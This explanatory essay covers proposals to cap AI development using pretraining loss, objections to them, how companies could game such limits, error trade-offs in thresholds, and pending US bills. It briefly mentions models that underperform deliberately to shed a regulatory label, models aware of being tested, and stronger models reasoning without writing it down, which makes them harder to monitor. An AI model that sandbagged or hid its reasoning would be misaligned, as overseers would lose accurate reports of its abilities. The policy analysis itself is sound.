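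*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test data falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be.

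That point may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At that pace, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

Loss has advantages as a warning sign. It doesn't saturate as quickly as an ordinary benchmark, it isn't limited to the abilities someone thought to test, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit.

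First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan compared losses with results on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the fitted scale that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
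| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so the Claude figures can't be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic also tested its models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which may favour Claude. Neither problem affects the comparison among OpenAI's models, which is enough to support Kaplan's argument.

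Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would therefore have missed nearly all of the progress in between.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. Customers never see the loss, and a change late in pretraining could raise it without harming the finished product. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Hobbhahn and colleagues made the same argument from reputation, and it has the same weakness here, because limits on development matter most for models that companies use internally, and those have no customers. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index in November, compared with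 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Staff would notice if an internal model did their work badly, but not necessarily if somebody had run the official test carelessly.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot this at once, but they might miss a subtler version. It may also be unclear whether some ordinary changes to training count as gaming.

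Loss per token also depends on how a company divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. This seems fixable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all companies, and measuring loss per character would remove the effect of token size.

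Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan concedes that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

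The figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would presumably find its own index more convenient than OpenAI's measure. According to Faisal, Kaplan treats loss as evidence of a minimum level of capability, not a maximum. In that case, a low loss could be a good reason to impose duties on a model, but a high loss should never exempt one.

Larsen and colleagues would still adopt OpenAI's limit as one part of a larger set of rules. Their main concern is that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it, those unused discoveries could let AI capabilities catch up very quickly. Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside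 the companies would check the results, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having such evaluators.

### False alarms and misses

Every threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Vanschoren warns that an overly broad label could burden small developers and hold back useful work, while a narrow one could leave serious dangers unaddressed. Combining two tests changes how often each error occurs but can't eliminate these errors.

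Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. A capability test and a safety test each catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of the others, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for extra duties | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | Harmless models flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one particular test | 8 | 18 |
| Flagged by both tests | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Flagged by either test | 9.6 | 32.4 |

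Flagging a model when either test identifies it as dangerous, instead of relying on one test, catches 1.6 more dangerous models but also 14.4 more harmless ones, or nine false alarms for each extra catch. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much damage as burdening a harmless one. That is surely true for models that could help with a biological attack, but not for models whose errors do little harm.

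Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same choice in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they define which of a company's activities should count towards a limit on AI research. They prefer false alarms, partly because companies will relabel their work to avoid the limit. But they reject the simplest rule, counting everything, because companies would then have no reason to spend their remaining computation on safety. A regulator that put every model in the top category would create a similar problem, since developers would gain nothing from building a less dangerous model.

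### After a model crosses the line

The number of false alarms a regulator can tolerate depends on what happens to the models the rule catches. Suppose extra tests cost €2 million and would prevent €100 million of damage if the model is dangerous. The tests are worth requiring if the chance of danger is above 2%. Blocking the model might cost €50 million in lost benefits and prevent €200 million of damage if it is dangerous, so blocking makes sense only if the chance is above 25%. A capability score could therefore be strong enough evidence to require the tests but too weak to justify blocking the model.

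A high score should lead to closer testing, stronger security and incident reporting, roughly as it does in the EU. Before restricting or blocking a model, a regulator needs evidence about what the model does in dangerous fields and how well its safeguards hold. The regulator should also be able to remove the label from a model, but only if it runs the tests itself, because a company that wants to lose the label has an incentive to make its model underperform deliberately.

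Three major proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the federal government to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None was law on December 4, 2026, when Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
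| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

False alarms would do the most harm under the MONITOR Act, because every model in its scope, including the harmless ones, would have to wait for approval. The Act would also make a regulatory label more like an endorsement, because a vendor could truthfully say that the government had approved its model. The benefits office would then have to find out what the approval covered.

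Approval at release also comes too late for models that a company uses only internally. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could reach those models, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic's index rose 16 points between Fable 5 in June and the company's strongest internal model in November. Any threshold that Congress wrote into the law now would probably be out of date before it applied. Letting the regulator set and revise the threshold, as the Commission can, would be safer.
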